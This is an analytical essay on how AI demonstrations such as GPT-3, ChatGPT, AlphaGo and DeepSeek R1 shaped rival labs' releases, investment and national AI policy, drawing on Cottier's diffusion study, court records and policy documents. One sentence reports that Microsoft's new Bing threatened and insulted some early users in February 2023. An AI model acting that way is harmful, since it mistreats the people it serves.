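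### GPT-3 and the laboratories that could copy it

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The most detailed account of how similar models spread is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities. Its nine case studies cover GPT-3 itself, two clearly weaker models, and six models that were comparable to GPT-3 or better.

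In December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind produced Gopher, the first model to outperform it. Meta finished OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, in May 2022. Cottier estimates that the cost of the final training run fell from about $12 million for GPT-3 to about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, mainly because of better chips. By the same estimates, the core team had 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B.

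Most organisations that wanted a model like GPT-3 could not pay for the computing. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to copy GPT-3 but never got enough chips. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of this kind in the two years after GPT-3's release came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. A demonstration alone did little to help small groups, because they already believed such a model was worth building.

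DeepMind and Google, by contrast, had the chips, data and engineers. In Cottier's judgement, they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and improved predictably with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most accelerated the spread of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free training software. This closely matches the example of the sceptical directors.

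The publicity for GPT-3 came more from users than from OpenAI. The company published a deliberately dull paper on 28 May, without its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July, after people with early access posted examples on Twitter. The researcher Toby Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets on GPT-3 from ten days that month and found that the most popular showed it writing working software.

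#### Where the six months come from

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. He first asked when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size from the earlier trend alone.

| Method | Expected after GPT-3's real date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
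| Same trend, allowing for an unusually large model | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's impression | 12 months | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 months | |

He then lowered the figure from 11 months to six. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise, and large laboratories had been taking more interest in such models since 2018. He also widened the interval, because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning.

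The result depends heavily on how the methods are weighted. The average trend alone would give more than two years, and the second method alone only two months. Cottier also uses the six-month estimate, with the same interval, for how long another developer would have taken to discover a comparable model if OpenAI had published nothing. He derived one estimate from the other, so their agreement doesn't further support either.

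Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun to build larger language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". By the prior-plans test, GPT-3 strengthened an existing project. Cottier's central estimate is that Gopher would otherwise have been ready in June 2021 instead of December 2020. His interval runs from January 2021 to June 2022.

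Cottier could not tell whether the push came from the paper, the excitement in July or what researchers at different companies heard privately. The difference matters to a laboratory deciding what to withhold, because if rivals were reacting to gossip, a quieter launch would not have changed their response.

After GPT-3, rivals took longer to make a similar model public than to build one. DeepMind published Gopher about a year after training it. The first rival model to become public was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, a year after GPT-3, and Cottier thinks that such projects probably started because of GPT-3. If OpenAI had not made GPT-3 public, outsiders might have waited longer than six months to learn what a model of this size could do.

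### Chatbots that existed before ChatGPT

In November 2022, by contrast, at least six chatbots besides ChatGPT were running, and people could already use some of them.

| Chatbot | Developer | Access before 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Open to the American public from August |
| LaMDA | Google | Limited public trial from August |
| Character.AI | A company founded by former LaMDA developers | Public test version from September |
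| Sparrow | DeepMind | A paper in September, no public access |
| Sydney | Microsoft | Trials within the Bing search engine in India |
| Claude | Anthropic | Research and private testing |

Meta's BlenderBot 3 had been available for almost four months when ChatGPT was released, and it had not drawn a comparable response. Meta also put Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, online on 15 November and withdrew the public version within three days, after users showed that it produced confident nonsense. To have an effect like ChatGPT's, a lab needed more than a good enough model. Google and Anthropic probably had one, and ChatGPT's release made them willing to open their models to the public and tolerate the mistakes.

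### Which releases came sooner

Google responded to ChatGPT publicly and quickly. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", though the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said he had not issued one himself. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had first presented in 2021. Engineers could not have invented much in that time, so ChatGPT mainly affected Google's decision to release a chatbot.

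We can only guess how long Google would have waited to release a chatbot without ChatGPT. One participant in an online debate about OpenAI thought in 2023 that Google and others had been about six months from releasing something similar when ChatGPT launched. If so, Google's chatbot would have appeared around the end of May 2023, and ChatGPT brought it forward by about two months. If Google's worries about its reputation would have delayed the release further, ChatGPT brought it forward by more.

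Anthropic said it had held Claude back because it was ahead of publicly available chatbots. ChatGPT narrowed that gap, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023. If the company's account of its policy is right, Claude would have stayed private until another developer released a strong chatbot.

Microsoft began work on its new Bing months before ChatGPT was released. Jordi Ribas, who led the work, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer and that his team had then begun to build search around it. The model was an early form of GPT-4. Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February. ChatGPT may have affected the launch date and certainly increased the audience.

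Meta's case is similar. It announced LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers, on 24 February 2023. Its paper reports about five months of development on 2,048 chips, so the project must have started around September 2022. The parameters leaked within days. In July, Meta let most companies use the next version, Llama 2, for free. That step was easier once customers wanted chatbots, although Meta had already shared OPT-175B with researchers in May 2022.

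### Changes inside the companies

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, after running them separately since it bought DeepMind in 2014. Pichai's announcement attributed the merger to the fast pace of progress and did not mention ChatGPT. Still, the merger came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the combined laboratory's first big task was Gemini, a direct competitor to OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind has lasted, so the merger passes the persistence test better than most of the changes of that winter. Without internal papers, we can't know how far managers had discussed a merger before ChatGPT's release.

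Three days after Meta announced LLaMA, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, combined the company's generative AI teams into one product group. A copyright lawsuit brought by authors later made some of the group's messages public. In October 2023 the group's head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, told a researcher that Meta's goal had to be GPT-4, and that it needed to learn to build frontier models and win the race. The message shows that a rival's model had become Meta's target, but it refers to GPT-4, which had been out for seven months, rather than to GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

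ChatGPT may also have helped Google keep its Chrome browser. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta decided not to make the company sell Chrome in the American government's case against its search monopoly. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, since chatbots posed a threat to Google's position that had not existed when the case began.

### Budgets

Another court record from that case shows how a demonstration can lead to an investment. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. Scott wrote that he had at first dismissed the competition between OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain to beat humans at games. He took them more seriously once they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. After comparing Microsoft's systems with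 Google's, he became "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. The email is unusually direct evidence of how demonstrations affect rivals, though it predates GPT-3. It also shows that the same demonstration can persuade some audiences and not others. Victories at games had impressed the public far more than language models had, but they had not persuaded Scott.

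The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about an investment. ChatGPT therefore probably did not prompt the much larger investment that Microsoft made in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion, but it could have raised the price or sped up the deal.

Anthropic received more new money relative to its size. Google had agreed to invest about $300 million by early 2023, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors in spring 2023 that it planned to spend about $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It argued that companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. If investors believe a prediction like that, it makes a race more decisive in the sense that Emery-Xu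 and colleagues warn about. The large companies were slower to change their total capital spending, and Meta's fell in 2023.

#### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks

Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, criticised Paul Christiano in the dispute about ChatGPT. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, so the dispute was partly about the effects of Christiano's work.

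Habryka proposed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable. He expected GPT-4 would have impressed people anyway, so he thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also objected that if everyone credited single events so generously, the combined effects would far exceed total investment.

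The two came closer once they compared totals. Habryka was thinking of $200 billion to $500 billion of investment in 2023, including what large companies spent internally. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, which is 2 to 5 per cent of that total. He also corrected his own argument about how separate influences add up. When influences are independent, their squares add, so a hundred of them, each worth $10 billion up or down, would produce a typical variation of only √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion.

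They still disagreed on what the money did to timing. A simple calculation shows why. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, and higher spending permanently raises it by a fraction x, developers reach every level earlier by

ln(1 + x) / ln(g) years.

With compute growing fourfold a year, the competing assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Lasting rise in effective spending | Time gained |
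|---|---|---|
| $10 billion out of $200–500 billion | 2–5% | about 1 to 2 weeks |
| The same, but each dollar counts 3 to 5 times | 6–25% | about 2 to 8 weeks |
| $10 billion out of $50 billion | 20% | about 7 weeks |

The first row matches Christiano's conversion of 2 to 5 per cent into one or two weeks. The second uses Habryka's guess that this money did three to five times as much to speed up human-level AI as most investment, because it was aimed more directly at that goal. The third follows another participant, who doubted that large companies could hire and build fast enough to spend hundreds of billions, and estimated their combined total at closer to $50 billion.

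Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks for the whole ChatGPT release, compared with Christiano's one to four. His guess was higher than any row in the table because he included a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

A steady percentage rise in spending only brings development forward, and an estimate based on one year's investment does not measure whether spending also began to grow faster every year. If the extra money lasted only a year, most of the gain would fade, and Christiano estimated the effect at under a week.

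### Is progress limited by compute or by ideas?

All of these estimates assume that spending speeds up AI progress by buying more compute. Participants in a related debate about OpenAI's overall influence used two deliberately extreme scenarios. In one, only the price of computing determines when human-level AI arrives, so GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave researchers models to study sooner and the public an earlier warning without changing that date. In the other, only ideas determine the date, so each idea that arrives early also brings it forward.

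The participant who set out these pictures thought the one driven by ideas was closer to reality. He guessed, with little confidence in the number, that without OpenAI something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later, because few organisations would have both bet on making GPT-2 so much larger and invested in RLHF.

The estimate of three to seven years is compatible with Christiano's estimate of weeks because it covers everything OpenAI did over several years. Christiano considered only the decision to release one product, at a time when Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had similar systems. The longer estimate is harder to reconcile with Cottier's view that another developer would have matched GPT-3 within about six months. If Cottier is right, most of the three to seven years would have to come from steps after GPT-3.

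The argument that demonstrations are harmless because computing prices set the pace of AI development also has a weakness, since it holds only if spending stays the same. The price of computing may fall regardless of demonstrations, but companies decide how much to buy. If the price halves every two years, a company that doubles its budget reaches any given amount of compute two years sooner. A demonstration that persuades investors to spend more can therefore bring an advance forward, even where compute is the only limit.

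Another participant questioned whether the lost time was worth much. He argued that most safety research done before language models rested on wrong assumptions about what advanced AI would be like, so having the models earlier also let useful research start earlier. His argument works if the gap between such models and human-level AI can vary, but if the gap is fixed, researchers get the same amount of useful time whenever the models arrive.

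### Did research methods change?

The basic training method was the same before and after ChatGPT. By September 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind had both trained chatbots with human feedback, and OpenAI had used human feedback to train the models it sold to programmers. Christiano expected that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect on the public, and that OpenAI's team would have used reinforcement learning from human feedback or something equally good in any case.

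Habryka thought the training method, RLHF, mattered more. Companies feared that their chatbots would give offensive answers, and he argued that RLHF gave them finer control over a chatbot's behaviour. He cited the new Bing, which threatened and insulted some of its first users in February 2023, as a sign of what happened without RLHF, though he was partly speculating about how Microsoft had trained it.

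Publication habits changed more visibly. In March 2023, OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, data or training, citing competition as well as safety. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after the work had become a product. Researchers at other laboratories, including those who developed GPT-3 and ChatGPT, had built on Google's papers for years.

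Laboratories would have become somewhat more secretive even without ChatGPT. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities used evidence from the spread of GPT-3 to estimate a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about language models. OpenAI and DeepMind had already delayed publishing their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher. ChatGPT probably turned this gradual, cautious change into policy, because it showed that another company could earn more from Google's published ideas than Google did. Meta moved in the opposite direction by making its models freely available.

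### OpenAI's forecast of acceleration

OpenAI tried to predict the effect of releasing its next model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In the documents it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, it used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release would set off a race, lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

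OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in prediction contests how changes to the timing, publicity and way of selling GPT-4 would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI cautioned, from its own recent experience, that quiet communication may achieve little when a new ability is easy for anyone to try. GPT-3's dull paper and ChatGPT's launch as an "early demo" had both shown this.

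OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March with a live video demonstration, without waiting the extra six months. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on the model for five weeks, so a partner's product had already shortened the delay OpenAI had chosen.

OpenAI published neither the forecasters' probabilities nor the indicators they used, and it does not appear to have scored the forecasts. The main prediction would be hard to score anyway, because it was about a delay that never happened. A separate OpenAI study predicted that GPT-4's international effect would come mostly through demand for competing products in other countries. The Chinese company Baidu had already announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 7 February, so its presentation of the product two days after GPT-4's release does not confirm that prediction.

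## Were AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1 turning points for national AI policy?

Governments as well as companies can respond to a foreign demonstration, and commentators have called two AI events "Sputnik moments" because governments seemed to respond so strongly. The first was the AlphaGo program's run of victories at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The second was the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

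The term "Sputnik moment" implies that a foreign success surprised a country and that its government then did something it would not otherwise have done. Even the original Sputnik only partly fits that description, because American missile and satellite programmes were well advanced by 1957.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then had it play against itself. The program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, and China's Ke Jie three to nil in Wuzhen in May 2017.

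### South Korea's trillion won

Two days after Lee Sedol's last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won (about $863 million at the time) in AI by 2020. The plan included a research centre backed by companies such as Samsung, LG, Naver and Hyundai (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*). President Park Geun-hye said that the country had learned the importance of AI before it was too late, thanks to the "AlphaGo shock".

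A government can hardly design a five-year programme in two days, and some of the work clearly began before the match. In 2013 the science ministry promised a computer that would be the country's quiz champion by 2017. On 15 February 2016, three weeks before the match, a researcher at a state electronics institute submitted *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* (Kim, 2016), a journal article proposing a national AI policy with long-term research, new laws and more training. The article shows that specialists had proposals ready, but not that ministers had accepted them.

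The evidence from the week of the match is harder to interpret. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published on the day of the last game, reported that the science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work and would support a private AI institute. The trade ministry planned to raise its yearly research funding for robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion to 20 billion won. "Speed up" suggests the projects already existed, but officials could have been reacting to the match, since Lee Sedol had lost the first three games by then.

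The best evidence about the money comes from *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구* by Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state agency that evaluates science spending. Lee calculated that the government was already spending 135.2 billion won on AI and related fields in 2016. Projecting that to 2020, he found that existing programmes would have cost 744.1 billion won over the five years anyway. Only about 260 billion won of the famous trillion, or roughly a quarter, could therefore have been extra spending.

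Also, little of the existing funding went to the methods behind AlphaGo. In 2016, brain science received 47.6 billion won and machine learning received 2.9 billion, about 2 per cent of the total. Yet the experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important core AI technology. Lee also reports that ministries and companies competed for the new funds, and that some relabelled old projects as AI. According to ETNews, the government's new technology strategy in May 2016 included two programs that research institutes were already developing, one for language and one for images.

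The private institute opened in October 2016 with money from seven conglomerates. In December Parliament impeached Park, the programme's main sponsor, over a corruption scandal, and she lost office the following March, within a year of announcing the programme. A ten-year retrospective, ZDNet Korea's *[알파고 10년 ①] 이세돌, 韓 AI 출발점됐다* (2026), compares the response to cramming for an exam. Companies set up AI departments and bought systems without the data or business plans to use them, universities could not easily expand their courses, and many of the best graduates went abroad.

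The retrospective treats the Government of South Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2019) as the more important starting point for policy. The strategy set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget, 50 per cent more than in 2019. That one-year increase of nearly 570 billion won was more than twice what the AlphaGo plan had added over five years, though it covered a broader range of technology.

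AlphaGo changed what South Korea's leaders said about AI much more than it changed the budget. McFaul and colleagues also consider the government's method familiar, because South Korean governments have directed money into chosen industries since the first five-year plan of 1962. The match probably brought forward a programme that would have come soon anyway, and the rush may have made it worse.

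### What AlphaGo added to China's plans

The main evidence that AlphaGo was a turning point for China is what participants said afterwards. Two professors who had advised the government on its July 2017 AI plan told The New York Times that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol had been a "Sputnik moment" for officials. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, repeats their account and calls the match one turning point in how China saw AI. He also reports that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose more sharply after the match than at any other time in 2016.

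Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google in China and now invests in Chinese AI companies, did most to spread the idea that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment. In a passage from his 2018 book that the Asia Society reproduces, he says that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol and that the country fell into an AI "fever" overnight. He concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik. The anthropologist Gabriele de Seta is also cautious, calling it a "quasi-Sputnik moment".

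Writers also disagree about which match it was. Newsweek (2019) and South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* apply the phrase to Ke Jie's defeat, which came fourteen months after Lee Sedol's. The dates of the two matches can be checked against those of Chinese plans, most of which Ding lists.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The Internet Plus initiative, which aims to spread digital technology through the economy, includes AI |
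| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| April 2016 | Three ministries publish a plan for robotics |
| May 2016 | Four agencies publish a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| Late 2016 | A plan for new industries ranks AI sixth of 69 major tasks |
| February 2017 | AI joins a list of national research megaprojects |
| March 2017 | The premier's yearly report mentions AI for the first time |
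| **May 2017** | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie** |
| July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes its AI plan |

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain most of the State Council's AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's completion date as 8 July, only six weeks after the match. By then the government had already made AI a megaproject, a status that brings substantial research money.

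Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible trigger. The May 2016 plan came ten weeks later, but that was little time for four agencies to agree on it, and the plan carried out part of an initiative from the year before. The megaproject is harder to judge. It began as a Chinese Academy of Engineering proposal called Artificial Intelligence 2.0, and the government added it to the list seven months after announcing the other 15 projects. This suggests that AI became more important to the government during those months, but it doesn't show whether the academy had the idea before or after the match.

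In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) interpret the earlier documents as a deliberate effort to develop AI that began before the supposed Sputnik moment. They add that these documents presented AI as one technology among many until the 2017 plan changed this. This interpretation fits the table, since officials had an AI policy before AlphaGo but had not yet made AI a national priority.

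#### What the 2017 plan changed

The State Council set targets for China to keep up with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted the core AI industry's output to pass 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

Ding compares the first target with a market researcher's estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017. On that estimate, output would have had to grow tenfold in three years, or about 115 per cent a year. The later targets required only 20 to 22 per cent a year. The first target may have been based on a higher estimate, or it may have been set high to impress local officials.

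Local officials mattered because the central government left much of the work to them. Roberts and colleagues describe the plan as a stamp of approval that made AI projects safer for local governments to support. Some had already acted, including Tianjin, which announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. Within the central government, the plan gave the science ministry the lead and left out the other agencies behind the 2016 plan, but the body that eventually ran the new plan had 15 offices. Ding cites this as evidence that ministries were already competing for control.

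National attention to AI lasted longer in China than in South Korea. Xi Jinping mentioned AI in his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2017, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* notes that two books on AI appeared on the shelf behind him in his New Year message for 2018. By the persistence test, the 2017 plan raised AI's rank among national priorities.

#### Would the plan have come anyway?

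American policy could explain much of the same evidence. Ding points out that the Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Chinese searches for AI jumped again. Some analysts see similarities between these reports and the 2017 plan, which suggests that its drafters had read them closely.

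Other governments were also planning for AI in 2016. Slides from SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, list a Japanese AI council set up in April, the Chinese plan of May, the American research strategy of October and a South Korean master plan in December. Kai-Fu Lee himself says that most Americans barely noticed the match against Lee Sedol, yet their government wrote a national AI strategy seven months later. A humiliating defeat at Go was therefore not necessary for such a strategy. Recent successes in recognising images and speech had given every government a reason to act.

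China still moved quickly by its own standards. Ding compares AI with biotechnology, which had a modest state programme for about eight years before the government made it a priority. AI went from being part of the Internet Plus initiative to having its own State Council plan in about two years. AlphaGo probably helped, perhaps bringing the plan forward by a year or so, but Chinese ministries had already chosen most of the plan's contents.

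American politicians used Sputnik to win votes for new laws, but the Chinese government blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Chinese officials did not need public alarm to pass a plan, and they seem to have been more worried about national pride.

### Was DeepSeek R1 a surprise?

DeepSeek is a laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with a preview of o1. R1 scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), compared with $60 for o1. Anyone could also download R1's parameters and use them commercially.

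A week later, on 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17 per cent. The company lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. Investors feared that if a Chinese laboratory could train such models cheaply, other companies would need fewer chips.

Investors had been slow to notice the evidence. On 26 December, DeepSeek had published V3, the model R1 was built on, with a report putting the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. By 27 January, that figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. DeepSeek was now getting more attention, since its app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The fall in Nvidia's shares was temporary, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

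#### Amodei's cost curve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the cost was nothing unusual. By his estimate, better methods cut the price of training a model of a given quality by about a factor of four each year. He thought V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models, which he counted as another factor of two. A laboratory that followed the trend would therefore spend about

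(cost of the American model) ÷ (4 × 2)

on a model like V3 a year later. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the true figure was $40 million, the trend predicts $5 million for V3, slightly less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

Amodei also warned against comparing that figure with an American company's whole budget, because it left out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, which would put its total spending much closer to that of American laboratories.

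Amodei had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and he was using the argument to support tighter controls on chip exports. But his arithmetic holds up fairly well under other assumptions. If costs fell threefold a year instead of fourfold, the trend would predict a cost of about $6.7 million, and V3 would be slightly cheaper than that. Such a small difference would not justify Nvidia losing a sixth of its market value.

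#### Misjudging China

Amodei did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected fall in costs. Many Americans had assumed that China was further behind. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, but changed his mind later that year.

People who followed Chinese laboratories had good reason to doubt such a long lead. DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese companies in May 2024 and previewed its reasoning model that November. Alibaba published the parameters of a smaller reasoning model the same month. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, said its own reasoning model had matched o1's results.

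By the runner-up test, R1 was hardly early. Moonshot had a comparable model at the same time, although it kept the parameters private, and in early March Alibaba released an open reasoning model that it claimed performed about as well as R1. Without DeepSeek, American investors would probably have learned the same thing about China's abilities within a few months. R1 changed their view of China so much because that view had been so wrong.

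Comparing DeepSeek R1 to Sputnik is misleading because the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, while R1 came close to matching a product that an American company had already released.

### American chip policy

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government banned exports of the H800 too in October 2023, but DeepSeek had already acquired the 2,048 it used to train V3. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was weaker at training but still good at running finished models.

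Both sides of the argument over these controls found support in R1. Opponents said the restrictions had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Reasoning models use a lot of computing power each time they answer a question, so R1 made chips like the H20 more valuable. Within two weeks of R1's release, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20.

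| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Biden administration announces worldwide licensing for advanced chips | Tighter, a week before R1 |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops the worldwide system | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15 per cent of revenue going to the government | Looser |
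| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent share | Looser |

The April decision is the one most likely to have resulted from R1, although some officials had wanted to restrict the H20 before then, and the restriction lasted only about three months. The later decisions reflected a different view, shared by Nvidia and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, that Chinese developers should depend on American chips. The United States was also negotiating with China over tariffs and rare minerals. Trade talks and lobbying, more than R1, probably explain why the rules were looser a year after its release than before it. R1 probably gave new arguments to both sides of the debate over chip controls.

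### Chinese companies and open models

In China, DeepSeek's success changed the behaviour of companies more than the direction of state policy. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the day R1 came out, before the model drew a reaction abroad. The following month, Liang joined the heads of much larger companies at a meeting with Xi Jinping. In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which aimed to have AI agents and smart devices in use across 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027. But the premier had announced AI Plus in March 2024, before R1's release, and it resembled the earlier Internet Plus policy.

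Adoption was much faster than this. Within weeks of R1's release, hospitals, carmakers and city governments were installing DeepSeek's models, which they could run on their own computers. Although Tencent had its own models, it began testing R1 in search on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Baidu added R1 to its search engine.

Baidu's decision to open its models is the clearest sign of a change in direction. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind closed ones. In February 2025 Baidu said it would publish the next version of its model Ernie, and did so on 30 June. Moonshot released the parameters of its model Kimi K2 in July, after keeping its earlier flagship models private.

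This openness began before R1. Alibaba had published its Qwen models since August 2023, and DeepSeek had published models since that November. China's 2021 five-year plan also encouraged open-source software. Chinese companies had practical reasons to give models away, because foreign customers are often reluctant to send them data but may be willing to run their models themselves. R1 showed companies that had kept their models closed how much attention and use an open release could bring.

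#### The American response

Eleven days after R1's release, Sam Altman was asked in an online discussion about publishing model weights. He replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing this was not its highest priority. In March, OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, and it released two in August. Altman's remark is unusually direct evidence that a rival's release influenced the decision. But OpenAI kept its best models closed. It launched the reasoning model o3-mini on the same day as Altman's remark, but this wasn't a response to R1, since OpenAI had promised in December to release it at the end of January.

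The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models and described them as having "geostrategic value". This went further than earlier policy but did not reverse it, since the Commerce Department had advised against restricting open models in July 2024 and recommended watching for risks instead. Meta, previously the leading American supporter of open models, became more hesitant. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it released.

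### How much people use Chinese open models

The best-known figures on use come from *State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to models from many companies. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year.

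Their share seems to have kept rising in early 2026. Chinese newspapers, citing OpenRouter's data, reported that in the week of 9 February Chinese models handled 4.12 trillion tokens and American models 2.94 trillion, which makes the Chinese share about 58 per cent of the combined total. Most of the leading Chinese models in that count were open.

OpenRouter's data overstate the share of cheap models because the service attracts programmers who compare prices and switch often. Large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed business customers in late 2025 and estimated that Chinese open models had only about 1 per cent of companies' paid use through programming interfaces. Neither Menlo, a large investor in Anthropic, nor Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, is neutral, but the difference between their figures probably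 has more to do with whom they counted than with these investments.

China's lead is smaller on a third measure, downloads. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, but they include people who run models on their own machines, whose use OpenRouter doesn't record.

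All three measures fit the view that R1 redirected AI development mainly towards openness, while capability continued on its earlier course. The change in openness passes the persistence test so far, because Chinese companies kept publishing strong models after the excitement had passed. R1's role in causing that change is less certain. Alibaba would have gone on releasing Qwen models without DeepSeek, and those models account for much of the Chinese share of downloads. Before R1, a few Chinese companies published their models openly, and R1 probably made this the norm. Companies could still abandon the practice, and Alibaba already keeps its largest Qwen models private.

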